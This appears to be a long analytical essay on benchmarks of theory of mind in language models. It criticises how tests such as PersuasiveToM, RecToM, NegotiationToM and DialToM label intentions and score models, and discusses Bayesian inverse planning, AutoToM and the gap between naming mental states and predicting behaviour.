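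The fourth premise is more open to challenge, because a strategy can be part of a plan. In the negotiation that Chan and colleagues print in full, the second camper asks which item his neighbour needs most. She answers that her family needs all three. He replies that there must be one her family needs most, and that the two of them could base a deal on it. He has apparently decided to learn her priorities before making an offer, and he keeps to that plan when she evades the question. Someone who recognises his reply as a second attempt to learn her priorities has partly inferred a commitment.

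A model earns no credit for seeing this connection. Both utterances have the label for discovering preferences, and a model can get each right by noticing that the speaker is asking about needs. No question covers whether he is still pursuing the same aim, or what he would do if she refused again.

Chan and colleagues have some evidence that the labels depend on more than an utterance's wording. In a separate experiment, they asked models to name the original negotiation strategies, then repeated the task with the speakers' labelled preferences in the prompt. All six models improved, with Claude 2.1 going from 27% to 35% and GPT-4 from 26% to 33%. The new prompt also told the model to imagine being the speaker, which may account for some of the gain. If the preferences did help, identifying a strategy depends partly on knowing what the speakers want. That would link the labels to desire,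 but would not show that the models expected anyone to stick to a decision.

The best defence of the questions is that recognising a speaker's purpose is valuable even if it has nothing to do with commitment. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that a speaker who means something by an utterance intends to produce an effect in her listener and intends the listener to recognise that intention. A camper who hears "That would leave me with no water" and replies "Yes, it would" has understood the sentence but not recognised it as a complaint. A machine that negotiates or recommends films needs to recognise such purposes. Defending the questions this way means accepting the objection's conclusion and treating the tests as measuring a different ability, which should have its own name.

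At least one recent test already separates intention from what a speaker implies. *ZenGen* (2026) introduces SoMBench, a 3,481-question test of social reasoning. It puts intention under the inference of mental states, alongside belief and desire. Under communication, it puts recognising what a speaker implies, which the researchers define with reference to Grice. A tester can therefore find that a model understands hints well but is poor at working out what people have decided to do.

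### Desires and intentions that have changed places

Some of the labels don't name a purpose either. PersuasiveToM labels "Persuade Alice to join the botanical garden tour" as Bob's *desire* in every turn. Yu and colleagues describe a persuader's desire as static because it represents his goal throughout the conversation. But persistence is a mark of intention, and Bob's goal has other marks of it. It concerns something he can do, which is to persuade her. It also leads him to look for means. When one argument fails, he keeps the goal and tries another, moving from the rarity of the flowers to the garden's history and then suggesting that they go shopping afterwards.

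This label is the test's best candidate for a commitment, because Bob spends the conversation trying to get Alice to come. He presumably also wants her to come, but he could want that without doing anything about it. GPT-4o's near-perfect score on this label still doesn't show that the model can infer commitments, because recognising who is persuading whom is enough to answer correctly.

Alice's *intentions* raise the opposite problem. Her labels in the first three turns describe her as wanting to go shopping, as "curious but not yet convinced", and as considering the idea but still wanting to shop. The first is a desire by Yu and colleagues' definition. In the second, she hasn't made up her mind, so she has no intention yet. In the third, she is still deliberating.

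These labels reflect how Yu and colleagues produced them. They had DeepSeek-V3 extract the persuadee's intention from a sentence, and gave it examples such as "Mary wants excitement" and "Oliver is concerned about failure". Wanting excitement is a desire, and worrying about failure is closer to an emotion. The example sentences are also written from the persuader's point of view (Mary wants excitement, so I'll appeal to her sense of adventure). An "intention" of this kind is the persuader's belief about what the persuadee wants. GPT-4o's 89% on these questions is good evidence that it can tell how a listener is responding, but not that it can infer what the listener intends.

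In RecToM, the seeker's sixteen fine-grained "intentions" include having already seen the recommended film, liking it and disliking it. A person can intend to tell someone that she has seen *Elf*, but she can't intend to have seen it. The coarse label for this group, giving feedback, names something the seeker is doing, but the fine-grained labels describe the content of her feedback. They overlap with the facts that Li and colleagues use for their belief questions.

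NegotiationToM has a similar fault in its most common label. CaSiNo's annotators marked 1,455 of some 4,600 utterances as non-strategic, meaning that they showed none of the listed strategies. Chan and colleagues relabelled these as "no clear intention". In the last turn of the negotiation printed in their paper, the second camper says "I will just take 3 firewood, 1 food, and 1 water" and asks whether that works for his neighbour. This is the conversation's clearest statement of what someone proposes to do, yet its label in the answer key is "no clear intention". Models did badly on this label. GPT-4's F1 was 9% without step-by-step reasoning and 29% with it. Some of its answers that were marked wrong may have been sensible descriptions of what the speaker intended.

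### How much of the difficulty comes from the format?

These conceptual faults would remain even if a model scored 100%. The low scores also have causes unrelated to what an intention is, and the number of correct answers per question is probably one of the largest. In RecToM, the belief and desire questions have one correct answer each, while the intention questions can have several, and a partly correct set earns no credit. Li and colleagues attribute the lower intention scores partly to this.

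Much newer models show the same pattern. *ZenGen* reports results on SoMBench for twenty models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Each scenario has several types of question, and the models averaged 94% on those with one correct option and 56% on those with more than one. The questions also differ in content, so the format may not explain the whole gap. But a test that used single-answer questions for desire and multiple-answer questions for intention could make intention look harder even if models understood both equally well.

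Fine distinctions add to the difficulty. Li and colleagues checked this by converting the models' fine answers into the corresponding coarse categories. DeepSeek-V3's score for the recommender rose from 30% to 45%, and GPT-4o's score for the seeker rose from 29% to 50%. In each case, the conversion corrected fewer than a third of the wrong answers, and the rest were wrong at the coarse level too. These figures don't support Li and colleagues' conclusion that most of the fine answers were at least in the right coarse category.

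Some of those "wrong" answers may be defensible. When the recommender calls *Elf* a funny Christmas film with Will Ferrell, the answer in the key is that the explanation draws on the seeker's past preferences. But the seeker had asked for a Christmas film without mentioning any past favourites, so the option for a non-personalised introduction seems to fit at least as well. In another example, the recommender says "Me too. Another good one is Spaceballs", and the key lists both recommending a film and explaining the recommendation, though the utterance contains hardly any explanation. People also disagreed with the key, scoring only 64% on the recommender's fine-grained labels.

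PersuasiveToM has only one correct answer per question, so multiple labels can't explain the models' low scores on the persuader's intentions. All eight models scored between 39% and 46% on these questions, with and without step-by-step reasoning. On the persuader's beliefs, they scored between 66% and 89%, with GPT-4o well ahead. GPT-4o had almost no advantage on intention, which suggests that the options or the answer key limited the scores. People reached 78%, though, so the labels aren't arbitrary.

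Yu and colleagues found that models too often chose the intention to make the other person feel accepted through "concessions, promises, or benefits". They suspect that training on human feedback has inclined models towards politeness. Their own example suggests a simpler explanation, that the answer key may be at fault. Bob tells someone who loves Paris that he understands, but that Bali has rafting, volcanoes and hidden waterfalls and would be perfect for making memories together. GPT-4o chose concessions, promises or benefits, but the answer marked correct is uniqueness or scarcity. GPT-4o's answer is at least as good, because Bob makes a small concession, lists several benefits and never says that any of them is rare.

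The option's wording adds to the problem. Under Cialdini's principle of reciprocity, a gift makes people feel obliged to return the favour. Yu and colleagues' version omits that obligation but keeps the benefits, and almost any persuader will mention benefits.

The term used in the question also matters in NegotiationToM. When Chan and colleagues asked for strategies instead of intentions, with no extra information about preferences, every model did worse. ChatGPT fell from 34% to 23% and Claude 2.1 from 37% to 27%, although they were classifying the same kind of utterance. The strategy version separates the speaker's needs from other people's, which adds one option and may account for some of the drop.

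Human disagreement is a plausible explanation for the low scores on showing empathy and promoting coordination, where the annotators' agreement was only 0.42. It is less plausible for undermining the other's requirements, where agreement was 0.72 but no model's F1 exceeded 17%. The models may have been bad at recognising that friendly concern about heavy firewood is really an attempt to talk someone out of wanting it. This is uncertain because only 131 utterances have the label, so a model that chooses labels too freely will have very low precision on it, and because the agreement figure comes from a sample of about 120 utterances, which would contain only three or four such remarks. A tester could find out more by collecting equal numbers of friendly and undermining questions about firewood and asking the models, for each, whether the speaker hopes the other camper will take less.

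## Can beliefs and desires be read off behaviour?

The dialogue tests depend on what people say, but someone watching a stranger can also form a view of what she believes and wants from what she does. Psychologists model this skill as inverse planning, in which the observer works back from an action to the beliefs and desires that would have made it reasonable. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) proposed this as an account of how people understand one another. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) used it to model how people attribute beliefs and desires together.

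Sindlar and colleagues' observer, which watched a game character enter a mall, could list the explanations that fitted but couldn't rank them. Inverse planning ranks them by Bayes' rule:

P(belief, desire | action) ∝ P(action | belief, desire) × P(belief) × P(desire)

The left side is the probability that the person has a particular belief and desire, given what she did. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the observer calculates the right side for every combination of belief and desire, then scales the results to add up to 1. The first term on the right is the predicted probability that someone with that belief and desire would act this way. The other two terms are the observer's prior probabilities, from before the person acted.

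The formula assumes that beliefs and desires are independent before the behaviour is observed, which fails if people tend to believe what they would like to be true. It also assumes that the person is roughly rational, meaning that she usually does what would best satisfy her desires if her beliefs were true.

### A walk to the far café

A woman walks past the turning for a near café and goes on to a far one. Before seeing this, an observer thinks there is a 0.7 chance that she prefers the near café and a 0.3 chance that she prefers the far one. He also thinks there is a 0.8 chance that she believes the near café is open and a 0.2 chance that she believes it is closed. The table shows the calculation.

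| She prefers | She believes the near café is | Prior | Chance of this walk | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | Open | 0.56 | 0.05 | 0.028 | 0.06 |
| Near | Closed | 0.14 | 0.95 | 0.133 | 0.31 |
| Far | Open | 0.24 | 0.90 | 0.216 | 0.50 |
| Far | Closed | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.057 | 0.13 |

The products add up to 0.434, and dividing each by this total gives the last column. The probability that she prefers the far café rises from 0.3 to about 0.63, and the probability that she believes the near one is closed rises from 0.2 to about 0.44.

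The walk is evidence for both conclusions, but either alone could explain it. If the observer learns that she believes the near café is open, the probability that she prefers the far one rises to about 0.89. If he learns that she believes it is closed, the probability falls back to its initial value of 0.3, because she would then have taken this walk whichever café she preferred.

### Food trucks

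Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues tested whether people's inferences follow this pattern in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (2017). They showed people short animations of a student looking for lunch. Three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) sometimes visit the campus, which has two parking spots. From his office, the student can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck and round the building, sees the Lebanese truck, then turns back and goes to the Korean one.

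Viewers concluded that he liked Mexican food best and Lebanese least, and that he had set out believing the Mexican truck was probably in the far spot. The scene contains no Mexican truck, so they had inferred a desire for something absent and a false belief about where it was.

The calculation has more steps than the café example because the student learns something on the way:

P(B₀, B₁, D, O, S | A) ∝ P(A | B₁, D) × P(B₁ | O, B₀) × P(O | S) × P(B₀, D, S)

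S is the situation, O is what the student sees of it, B₀ and B₁ are his beliefs before and after he sees it, D is his desires, and A is his action. From right to left, the terms cover the observer's priors, what the student can see from where he stands, how that changes his beliefs, and what he then does. Each step slightly lowers the value of his route. He is most likely to choose the action with the highest expected value, but sometimes chooses another. Baker and colleagues fitted a single number, β, to measure how reliably he chooses the best action.

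Sixteen people rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had originally believed about the far spot. In a second experiment, 176 people saw only the path of someone looking for his favourite food cart and had to infer where three hidden carts were. The table gives the correlations between people's average judgements and the predictions of four models, where 1 is a perfect linear match.

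| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Hidden carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full inverse planning | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| The person always knows the true situation | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Cues from movement, with no mental states | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

Removing either false beliefs or the effort of walking from the inverse-planning model made its predictions of desires worse as well as its predictions of beliefs, which supports the idea that people infer the two together. The cue-based model, which uses associations such as "he moved towards it, so he wants it", is a more serious rival. In the first experiment it predicted belief judgements about as well as inverse planning did, but only after Baker and colleagues fitted ten weights to people's answers. In the second experiment they fitted 48 new weights, and it still did much worse than inverse planning.

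The correlation of 0.91 for desires mostly reflects differences between broad types of scenario. The 73 scenarios fall into seven types, such as going straight to the near truck or checking the far spot and coming back, and people's judgements of desire hardly varied within a type. Once Baker and colleagues controlled for type, the model's predictions for individual scenarios explained almost none of the remaining variation in these judgements. Judgements of belief varied more with the details of the scene, and the model predicted some of that variation.

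Baker and colleagues left out five further scenarios because the student's behaviour in them didn't fit the assumption of rationality, so the results don't cover what people infer when someone acts irrationally. The experiment also couldn't check whether people's inferences were right, because the student was a triangle on a screen and had no real beliefs or desires. Baker and colleagues suggest that people may assume others are rational even in areas where they aren't. If so, a tester who scores machines against human judgements would mark a machine down for avoiding this mistake.

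### Many explanations for the same act

The café calculation leaves two good explanations. The woman may prefer the far café, or she may prefer the near one and think it is closed. Seeing the same walk again doesn't help much to distinguish them. If she takes it on ten days, and her preference and belief stay the same throughout, the probability that she prefers the far café is about 0.59, slightly lower than after one day. Many pairs of belief and desire fit the same act, which is known as the identification problem.

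A different kind of observation is more useful, such as watching her on a day when she can see that both cafés are open, or after hanging a large "open" sign at the turning. But this works only if the observer is right about how she turns beliefs and desires into action. Suppose she is on a diet and avoids whichever café has the cakes she likes best, unless it is the only one open. Then, when she believes the near café is open, the chances of this walk are reversed, to 0.90 if she prefers the near café and 0.05 if she prefers the far one. The probability that she prefers the far café falls to about 0.10, although her walk is the same.

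Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this problem. They describe a person by a reward function, which specifies how much she values each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all her biases and limitations. They assume that the observer already knows what she would do in every situation, so watching her longer would give him no new information.

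Any reward function at all then fits her behaviour if the observer chooses a suitable planner. Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the description:

1. Any pair of planner and reward function that fits her behaviour also generates it. The pair therefore can't be much simpler than a bare description of the behaviour.
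2. A few lines of code turn that bare description into a silly pair that fits. In one such pair, she wants nothing and her planner produces this behaviour whatever she wants. In another, she values each action she takes for its own sake and is perfectly rational.
3. The silly pairs are therefore among the simplest that fit.
4. A sensible pair has to specify her biases in detail, and much of that information isn't in the behaviour. It is therefore probably more complex than the silly ones.
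5. So a preference for simplicity favours the silly pairs.

Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour doesn't even settle whether she wants something or its opposite. A woman who wants to reach the far café and plans well behaves exactly like one who wants to avoid it and always picks the worst means to her ends. The two descriptions are about equally simple, because turning one into the other takes only two minus signs, one on her desires and one on how she chooses.

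The first three steps and the point about opposites are proved, assuming a programming language in which operations such as "pick the largest" are short. The fourth step is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with examples of intricate human biases that a sensible planner would have to reproduce. In one well-known experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine.

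One reply is to observe people in more environments. If people were perfectly rational, observing them in enough of them would reveal what they want, apart from harmless differences of scale. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but the ambiguity they describe comes from irrationality and can remain however many environments are observed. Other researchers have therefore built particular biases into the planner, such as short-sightedness or overvaluing immediate rewards, and inferred the biases and preferences together. This can work well when the list of biases is right, but behaviour alone can't confirm that it is.

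Another reply appeals to what people already assume about one another. People constantly judge what others want and when they are being irrational, and their judgements often agree. Since the proof applies to human observers too, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation. They call these normative assumptions and suggest giving them to machines. But the agreement is far from complete. They cite evidence that judgements of the same behaviour differ between cultures, and that people describe even their own values differently when the order of the questions changes. Asking the woman what she wants would therefore help, but it wouldn't be decisive.

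The proof applies to inference made without assumptions, but everyone who uses inverse planning makes some. The proof matters less for tests with simulated agents, because the tester wrote the planner and can tell the observer that the agent is roughly rational. For films of real people, the answer key depends on assumptions that the tester should state.

### Language models as a source of hypotheses

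Somebody had to choose the four combinations in the café table and assign a number to each. *CEMIR vs. FISER* (2026), a comparison of ways to recognise what people mean, describes reliance on hand-listed goals as a common limitation of Bayesian methods. A hand-written list can cover three food trucks, but not everything a person might say or do at home. Researchers have therefore started using language models to supply the possibilities and their probabilities.

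A system called CLIPS uses a language model to score how likely a person would be to give a particular instruction under each plan she might have. The robot in *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) builds things with a person whose target it can't see. For each possible target, a language model predicts what the person would do. In a second request, a model compares the predictions with what she did.

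Such systems can still be narrow. *MuMA-ToM*, a test with videos and descriptions of people interacting at home, came with its own inverse-planning system, LIMP. LIMP scored 76.6% on that test but only 6.5% on Hi-ToM, which asks about beliefs about other people's beliefs. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, tried to remove this restriction with a program that chooses which mental states to consider for each question:

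1. A language model extracts what happened and what people said, in order.
2. It proposes the smallest set of mental variables that could answer the question, looking only at the latest moment.
3. It suggests a few possible values for each variable, and the program discards the implausible ones.
4. It estimates each probability the calculation needs, such as how likely an action is given a belief and a goal. The program combines the estimates by Bayes' rule.
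5. If the answer is still too uncertain, the program adds another variable or goes back one moment in the story.

In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a florist named Kavya sees some fresh roses, and a monkey nibbles them without her knowledge. The program's first set of variables covers the state of the roses, what she sees and what she believes, which leaves it uncertain whether she thinks the roses are still fresh. But she has started to arrange a bouquet with them, which would be odd if she thought they were ruined. Adding her action to the program lets it use this as evidence of her belief.

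The program decides when to stop by scoring each set of variables:

U = −H − α|M|

H is the entropy of the answer, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when one answer is certain. |M| is the number of mental variables, and α is a small penalty for each, set at 0.02. The program stops when U reaches −0.693, the score for an even split between two answers with no penalty for variables. In the café example, a probability of 0.63 with two variables scores about −0.70, just below the threshold, so the program would look for earlier evidence, whereas at a probability of 0.89 it would stop.

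Because this rule tests only for certainty, the program would stop with the wrong answer if the language model were highly confident that Kavya had noticed the monkey. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the program sometimes overlooks a relevant variable, and that the language model can misjudge probabilities when several hypotheses are similar.

The table gives the accuracy figures from the published version of *AutoToM*, in which GPT-4o supplied the probabilities. ToMi and BigToM consist of short stories, while MMToM-QA combines video with long descriptions.

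| Test | GPT-4o alone | DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini (high effort) | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | AutoToM with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 77.0% | 89.4% | 73.1% | 78.0% | 88.3% |
| BigToM | 82.4% | 86.3% | 86.9% | 82.8% | 86.9% |
| MMToM-QA | 44.0% | 49.7% | 64.7% | 54.0% | 83.0% |
| MuMA-ToM | 63.6% | 63.4% | 70.0% | 82.6% | 81.4% |
| Hi-ToM | 50.0% | 56.5% | 75.0% | 73.5% | 72.5% |
| Average | 63.4% | 69.1% | 73.9% | 74.2% | 82.4% |

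Adding inverse planning to GPT-4o raised its score on every test, and by 39 points on MMToM-QA. Zhang and colleagues also say that AutoToM outperforms large reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Its average score is higher, but on each test except MMToM-QA, at least one of the three reasoning models equalled or beat it. Without MMToM-QA, AutoToM's average lead over Gemini shrinks from eight points to three. Explicit inverse planning seems to have helped most where the model had to track a long series of actions.

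AutoToM was almost as accurate when it chose the variables automatically as when people specified them, averaging 80.9% compared with 82.7% in an earlier version of the paper. Including every moment of the story required more computation and lowered accuracy, apparently because irrelevant events interfered with the model's inferences.

Zhang and colleagues also report that AutoToM's confidence in its answers is similar to people's. The accuracy figures can't show this because they record only which answer a system chose, not how strongly it favoured that answer.

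The accuracy figures are out of date. In June 2026, the leaderboard site Wizwand's *theory of mind reasoning* page listed a newer system, UserHarness, at 98.5% on MMToM-QA and 95.9% on MuMA-ToM. Wizwand gives human accuracy on MuMA-ToM as 93.5%. Language models have also improved without such help. A forum post, *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* (2026), reports that GPT-5.5 and three other recent models scored above 60 on a strict measure of belief tracking. The best model of 2023 had scored 12.3 on that measure, and people score 87.5. Inverse planning may therefore add less to a current model than the 19 points it added to GPT-4o's average.

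*MindZero* (2026) drops the explicit calculation because, its designers point out, real settings can allow infinitely many hypotheses, and planning forward from each one is slow. They train a model on video and language to produce likely hypotheses and their probabilities directly. This should be faster, but it loses a useful feature of AutoToM, which lets a tester look up which variable it left out or which probability it misjudged when it gets Kavya's belief wrong.

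### What is lost without intentions?

AutoToM can add goals, beliefs, observations and beliefs about other agents to its calculation, but it has no separate variable for intention. Baker and colleagues' model had none either, and they grouped intentions with goals and preferences as notions associated with desire. In *Intentional Commitment as Goal Perseverance in Human Planning*, Cheng, Zhao and colleagues observe that theory-of-mind researchers usually treat belief and desire as the default mental states to infer. When intention appears at all, it tends to mean the person's current goal.

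An account of a single undisturbed walk loses little by leaving out intention. Someone who knows that the woman is heading for the far café, and why, learns almost nothing more from being told that she intends to go there.

The omission matters when circumstances change. Suppose she prefers the near café but thinks it is closed, so she decides on the far one. At the turning she sees an "open" sign but keeps walking because she has made up her mind. The observer notes that she now believes the near café is open, applies the formula, and puts the probability that she prefers the far one at 0.89, mistaking persistence for preference. Cheng and colleagues found that people often persist in this way, so the mistake could be common.

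A modeller could add intention as a step between the agent's beliefs and desires and its action, so that P(action | belief, desire) becomes a sum over possible intentions of P(action | intention) × P(intention | belief, desire). But if the agent forms its intention afresh at every moment from its current beliefs and desires, the intention adds nothing to what those beliefs and desires already predict about its action. The modeller would have to let the intention depend on what the agent had already decided and include a rule for when the agent drops it, as Rao and Georgeff did for their agents.

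Partial plans raise a similar difficulty. Baker and colleagues note that people might say the student went round the building to see which truck was there, intending to eat at it if it was his favourite. Their model can predict the detour, because finding out is worth the walk, but it doesn't represent looking as a goal in itself. It also can't represent whether he had settled on the Korean truck as a fallback before he left the office or chose it only when he saw the Lebanese one. He would walk the same path either way, but he might have told a friend to meet him at the Korean truck only if he had already settled on it as a fallback.

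## Can a system that names the states use them to predict?

Inverse planning works backwards from an action, such as the walk to the far café, to the belief and desire behind it. To do this, it has to predict forwards how likely a person with that belief and desire would be to take that walk. The BDI framework needs both directions too, because it explains actions by the states that lead to them. Someone may correctly say that a woman wants groceries and believes the shop is open, but if they can't see why she might now go there, they don't understand the explanation.

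A language model could learn to name mental states without learning to use them to predict behaviour. For example, it could learn that people who say "I'm starving" want food without learning what hungry people tend to do next. A test of naming alone wouldn't reveal this gap.

### Predicting an opponent and still losing

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, introduced two terms that later tests use. *Literal* theory of mind is the ability to predict what others will do, and the paper counts inferring their beliefs, desires and intentions as a form of it. *Functional* theory of mind is the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to others. Testers usually assume that a person who can predict others will also act on the prediction. Riemer and colleagues argue that testers cannot assume this of a language model.

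They had open models play 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that made the same move every time. A win earned one point and a loss cost one. They measured functional theory of mind by regret, the difference between what the best response to this opponent would have earned (r*) and what the model earned (r), added up over the rounds t:

regret = Σₜ (r*ₜ − rₜ)

Llama-2-70B predicted its opponent's move correctly 97% of the time. If it had always played the winning reply to its own prediction, its average regret would have been 0.05 per round. Its actual regret was 0.97, close to the average of 1 for a player who chooses at random. Mixtral, the best of the language models, had a regret of 0.54, and a simple program that learned from past moves had 0.08.

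These models date from 2023, and Sohail and colleagues have since found that GPT-5 outperforms people at a version of the game. The experiment also doesn't test whether models can infer beliefs or desires, since counting past moves is enough to predict an opponent who always plays rock. But it shows that a model can predict correctly and then fail to act on its prediction, which *Agentic Large Language Models* calls the "knowing-doing gap".

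*SimpleToM* (2024), by Yuling Gu and colleagues, tests an earlier step, predicting a person's behaviour from her state of mind. It uses short everyday stories in which people differ in what they know. The leading models of the time were much better at identifying mental states than at predicting or judging behaviour, and their scores varied greatly across types of situation.

### Predicting from a profile alone

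Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026), in *DialToM*, tested this step with conversations between real people. They cut 2,450 counselling sessions, emotional-support chats and appeals for charitable donations into 5,943 segments of about 200 words, and set two tasks:

- **Inferring states.** The model reads a segment and chooses which of four statements is true of the client, support seeker or potential donor. Separate questions cover belief, desire, intention, emotion, knowledge and trust in the other speaker.
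- **Choosing the continuation.** The model sees only a profile made up of six such statements, without the conversation, and chooses which of four snippets comes next.

Yadav and colleagues withheld the conversation because a model that can see it might simply choose the snippet that best fits the topic.

Some of the intention questions are closer to Bratman's sense of intention than the dialogue-strategy labels are. One question is what a potential donor will do with her $2, and the options are to give $1, give it all, keep it all or put off the decision. But in other profiles the intention is "I will consider" something, which isn't a decision.

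The table shows results for six of the fourteen models, averaged over all items. The last two columns come from follow-up experiments, in which Yadav and colleagues changed the wrong options or the profile.

| Model | Inferring states | Choosing the continuation | Continuation, unrelated wrong options | Rejecting all options, altered profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 83% | not tested | 91% |
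| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 28% | 85% | 84% |
| GPT-5 | 95% | 16% | 82% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98% | 11% | 80% | not tested |
| GPT-4.1 | 94% | 10% | 81% | not tested |
| Mistral 24B | 68% | 6% | 78% | 99% |

Eleven of the fourteen models averaged above 80% on inferring mental states. Only the first two in the table beat chance (25%) at choosing the continuation. Yadav and colleagues conclude that most models can identify mental states but can't use them to predict how a conversation will continue. They call the continuation task a test of functional theory of mind, but it tests literal theory of mind as Riemer and colleagues define it, because the model predicts someone else's conduct and doesn't have to adapt its own.

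### Why would a model do worse than guessing?

A model guessing at random should get about a quarter of the continuations right. GPT-4.1 got 10% and Mistral 24B got 6%, so something must have drawn both models towards the wrong options. GPT-4o wrote the wrong options, while the right one is what people actually said.

In one counselling item, the client thinks that drinking is risky but hard to avoid socially, and wants to fit in at parties. In the real snippet, the counsellor asks whether it's easier to spend time with friends when there is alcohol, or whether the friends would like the client less without it. The client replies, "I guess, I mean, since it's just there." In another snippet, the counsellor asks whether peer pressure makes it hard to say no, and the client says that it sometimes does. This exchange fits the client's profile at least as well as the real one. In what appears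 to be the same item, GPT-5 settles on the peer pressure exchange in its reasoning, while Gemini 3 Pro rejects it as generic and picks the real one.

GPT-5's answer is poor evidence that the model can't predict from mental states, because someone with these beliefs and desires could have said either thing. One of the charity items has the same problem. All four snippets show a happy donor, and the one that appears to be real mentions a childhood church collecting coins, which nobody could have predicted from the profile.

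Yadav and colleagues tried to remove ambiguous items. Professional verifiers checked 1,000 of the 5,943 continuation items, and the scores are based on the 523 that passed. To show that these items have clear answers, the researchers gave 20 of them to a professional counsellor, who got them all right. A co-author with experience of assessing such sessions got 80%, as did Gemini 3 Pro. This is good evidence that some of the items are solvable. But all 20 came from counselling, and a counsellor's knowledge of how real sessions sound could help distinguish a transcript from an imitation.

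Scores rose by roughly 40 to 85 percentage points when Yadav and colleagues replaced the wrong options with snippets from unrelated points in the dialogues. They argue that this easier version lets models match topics without reasoning about mental states, which probably explains much of the gain. GPT-5 got 95% on counselling but 62% on the charity conversations, where every appeal is for the same charity and the topic may be less help. A fairer test would use options on the same topic that differ in one detail that the profile determines, such as whether someone who has decided to give $1 agrees to give $2.

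### What the follow-up checks add

Gemini 3 Pro might have scored highly because it had memorised the conversations, which were public. To check, Yadav and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each profile to contradict the original and added the option "none of the above", which was now correct. Gemini chose it 91% of the time, so it was using the profile. Mistral 24B did even better, at 99%, although it was almost always wrong on the original task. When the profiles were unaltered, models wrongly chose "none of the above" at most 11% of the time, so it wasn't simply their fallback answer.

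Yadav and colleagues use this check to defend the test, but it also weakens their main conclusion. To reject a continuation because it clashes with what someone believes and wants, a model has to connect mental states with behaviour, and even Mistral could apparently do that. But it couldn't pick the real continuation from several that fit the profile or nearly did.

Yadav and colleagues also gave Gemini's reasoning on the counselling items to weaker models, after masking references to the option letters. Mistral 24B rose from 6% to 60% and the smaller Mistral Nemo from 7% to 49%. GPT-5's reasoning raised them only to 7% and 12%. Yadav and colleagues infer that Gemini has a method of prediction that other models can follow. A simpler explanation is that the reasoning reveals which answer Gemini favoured. One printed example quotes the client's words from the chosen snippet, so a weaker model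 only has to find them among the options. GPT-5's reasoning would then help little because GPT-5 usually favoured a wrong answer.

The printed reasoning also raises doubts about how Gemini found the answers. In one case, it includes the remark that in datasets of this kind the profile is usually an interpretation of the correct snippet, which is a good guess about how the test was made. In another, Gemini treats the client's "Um, okay" as a sign of uncertainty, but hesitations also distinguish real speech from GPT-4o's writing. A tester could measure how much such clues help by giving Gemini the four snippets without any profile.

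When Yadav and colleagues restored the full conversation on a sample of 100 items, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 28% to 65%, but GPT-5 reached only 22.5%. They take this to mean that GPT-5 lacks the underlying ability, which is hard to reconcile with its scores above 80% in both follow-up experiments. In five of 50 samples, GPT-5's recorded reasoning was unrelated to the profile, so there may have been a technical fault.

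The scores for inferring states also have problems. GPT-4o wrote both the correct and the wrong statements, and other language models may interpret conversations similarly. When the models described the mental states in their own words, their descriptions matched people's less well. Gemini 3 Pro, acting as judge, gave the best model an average of 1.8 out of 3 for making the same basic claim as a human writer.

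Lay participants scored only 24% to 32% on inferring states, which is about chance. Yadav and colleagues attribute this to tempting wrong options, since participants who got a question wrong nearly always chose the same wrong answer. But the crowd workers had qualified by scoring at least 80% on a version of this task, and the verifiers agreed closely about the answers. A mix-up in the order of the options would also make participants score at chance while agreeing with one another. Whether or not that happened, the result is too strange to support the claim that models outperform people.

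The gap between naming mental states and using them to predict is probably smaller than the gap in the headline scores, because the models' scores for inferring states may be too high and their scores for choosing continuations understate what they can do.

### Guessing a speaker's next move

PersuasiveToM and RecToM also test prediction, but they let the model see the conversation. The model must predict which strategy a speaker will use next, or judge whether a given strategy would be effective. The table gives the best score any model achieved, with or without step-by-step reasoning.

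| Test | Question | Chance | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersuasiveToM | Persuader's next strategy | 25% | GPT-4o: 77% | 87% |
| RecToM | Recommender's next strategies | 3% | DeepSeek-V3: 27% | 87% |
| RecToM | Seeker's next strategies | 7% | GPT-4o: 49% | 85% |
| PersuasiveToM | Is the persuader's strategy effective? | 50% | GPT-4o: 98% | 98% |
| RecToM | Is the recommender's strategy effective? | 50% | DeepSeek-V3: 39% | 96% |
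| RecToM | Is the seeker's strategy effective? | 50% | Claude 3.5 Haiku: 39% | 97% |

In PersuasiveToM, step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4o's score on predicting the next strategy from 73% to 77%, and it helped most of the other models too. This makes sense if the task requires combining several facts about the persuadee. RecToM looks much harder, partly because a speaker can use several strategies at once and the model must name the exact set.

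RecToM also allows a comparison in the same format. Its coarse intention questions ask for the purpose of the current utterance, and its prediction questions ask for the purpose of the next one, using the same kinds of label. Models averaged 41% on the recommender's current utterance and 21% on the next. For the seeker, they averaged 56% and 31%. People scored between 83% and 87% on both kinds of question.

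This is better evidence of a gap than the difference between the two benchmarks, but the human scores are odd, because predicting a remark should be harder than classifying one you can read. Unless these conversations are extremely predictable, the participants may have had help that the models lacked. A correct prediction also doesn't require inferring mental states if the conversation follows a routine, as when a recommender asks about someone's taste and then suggests a film.

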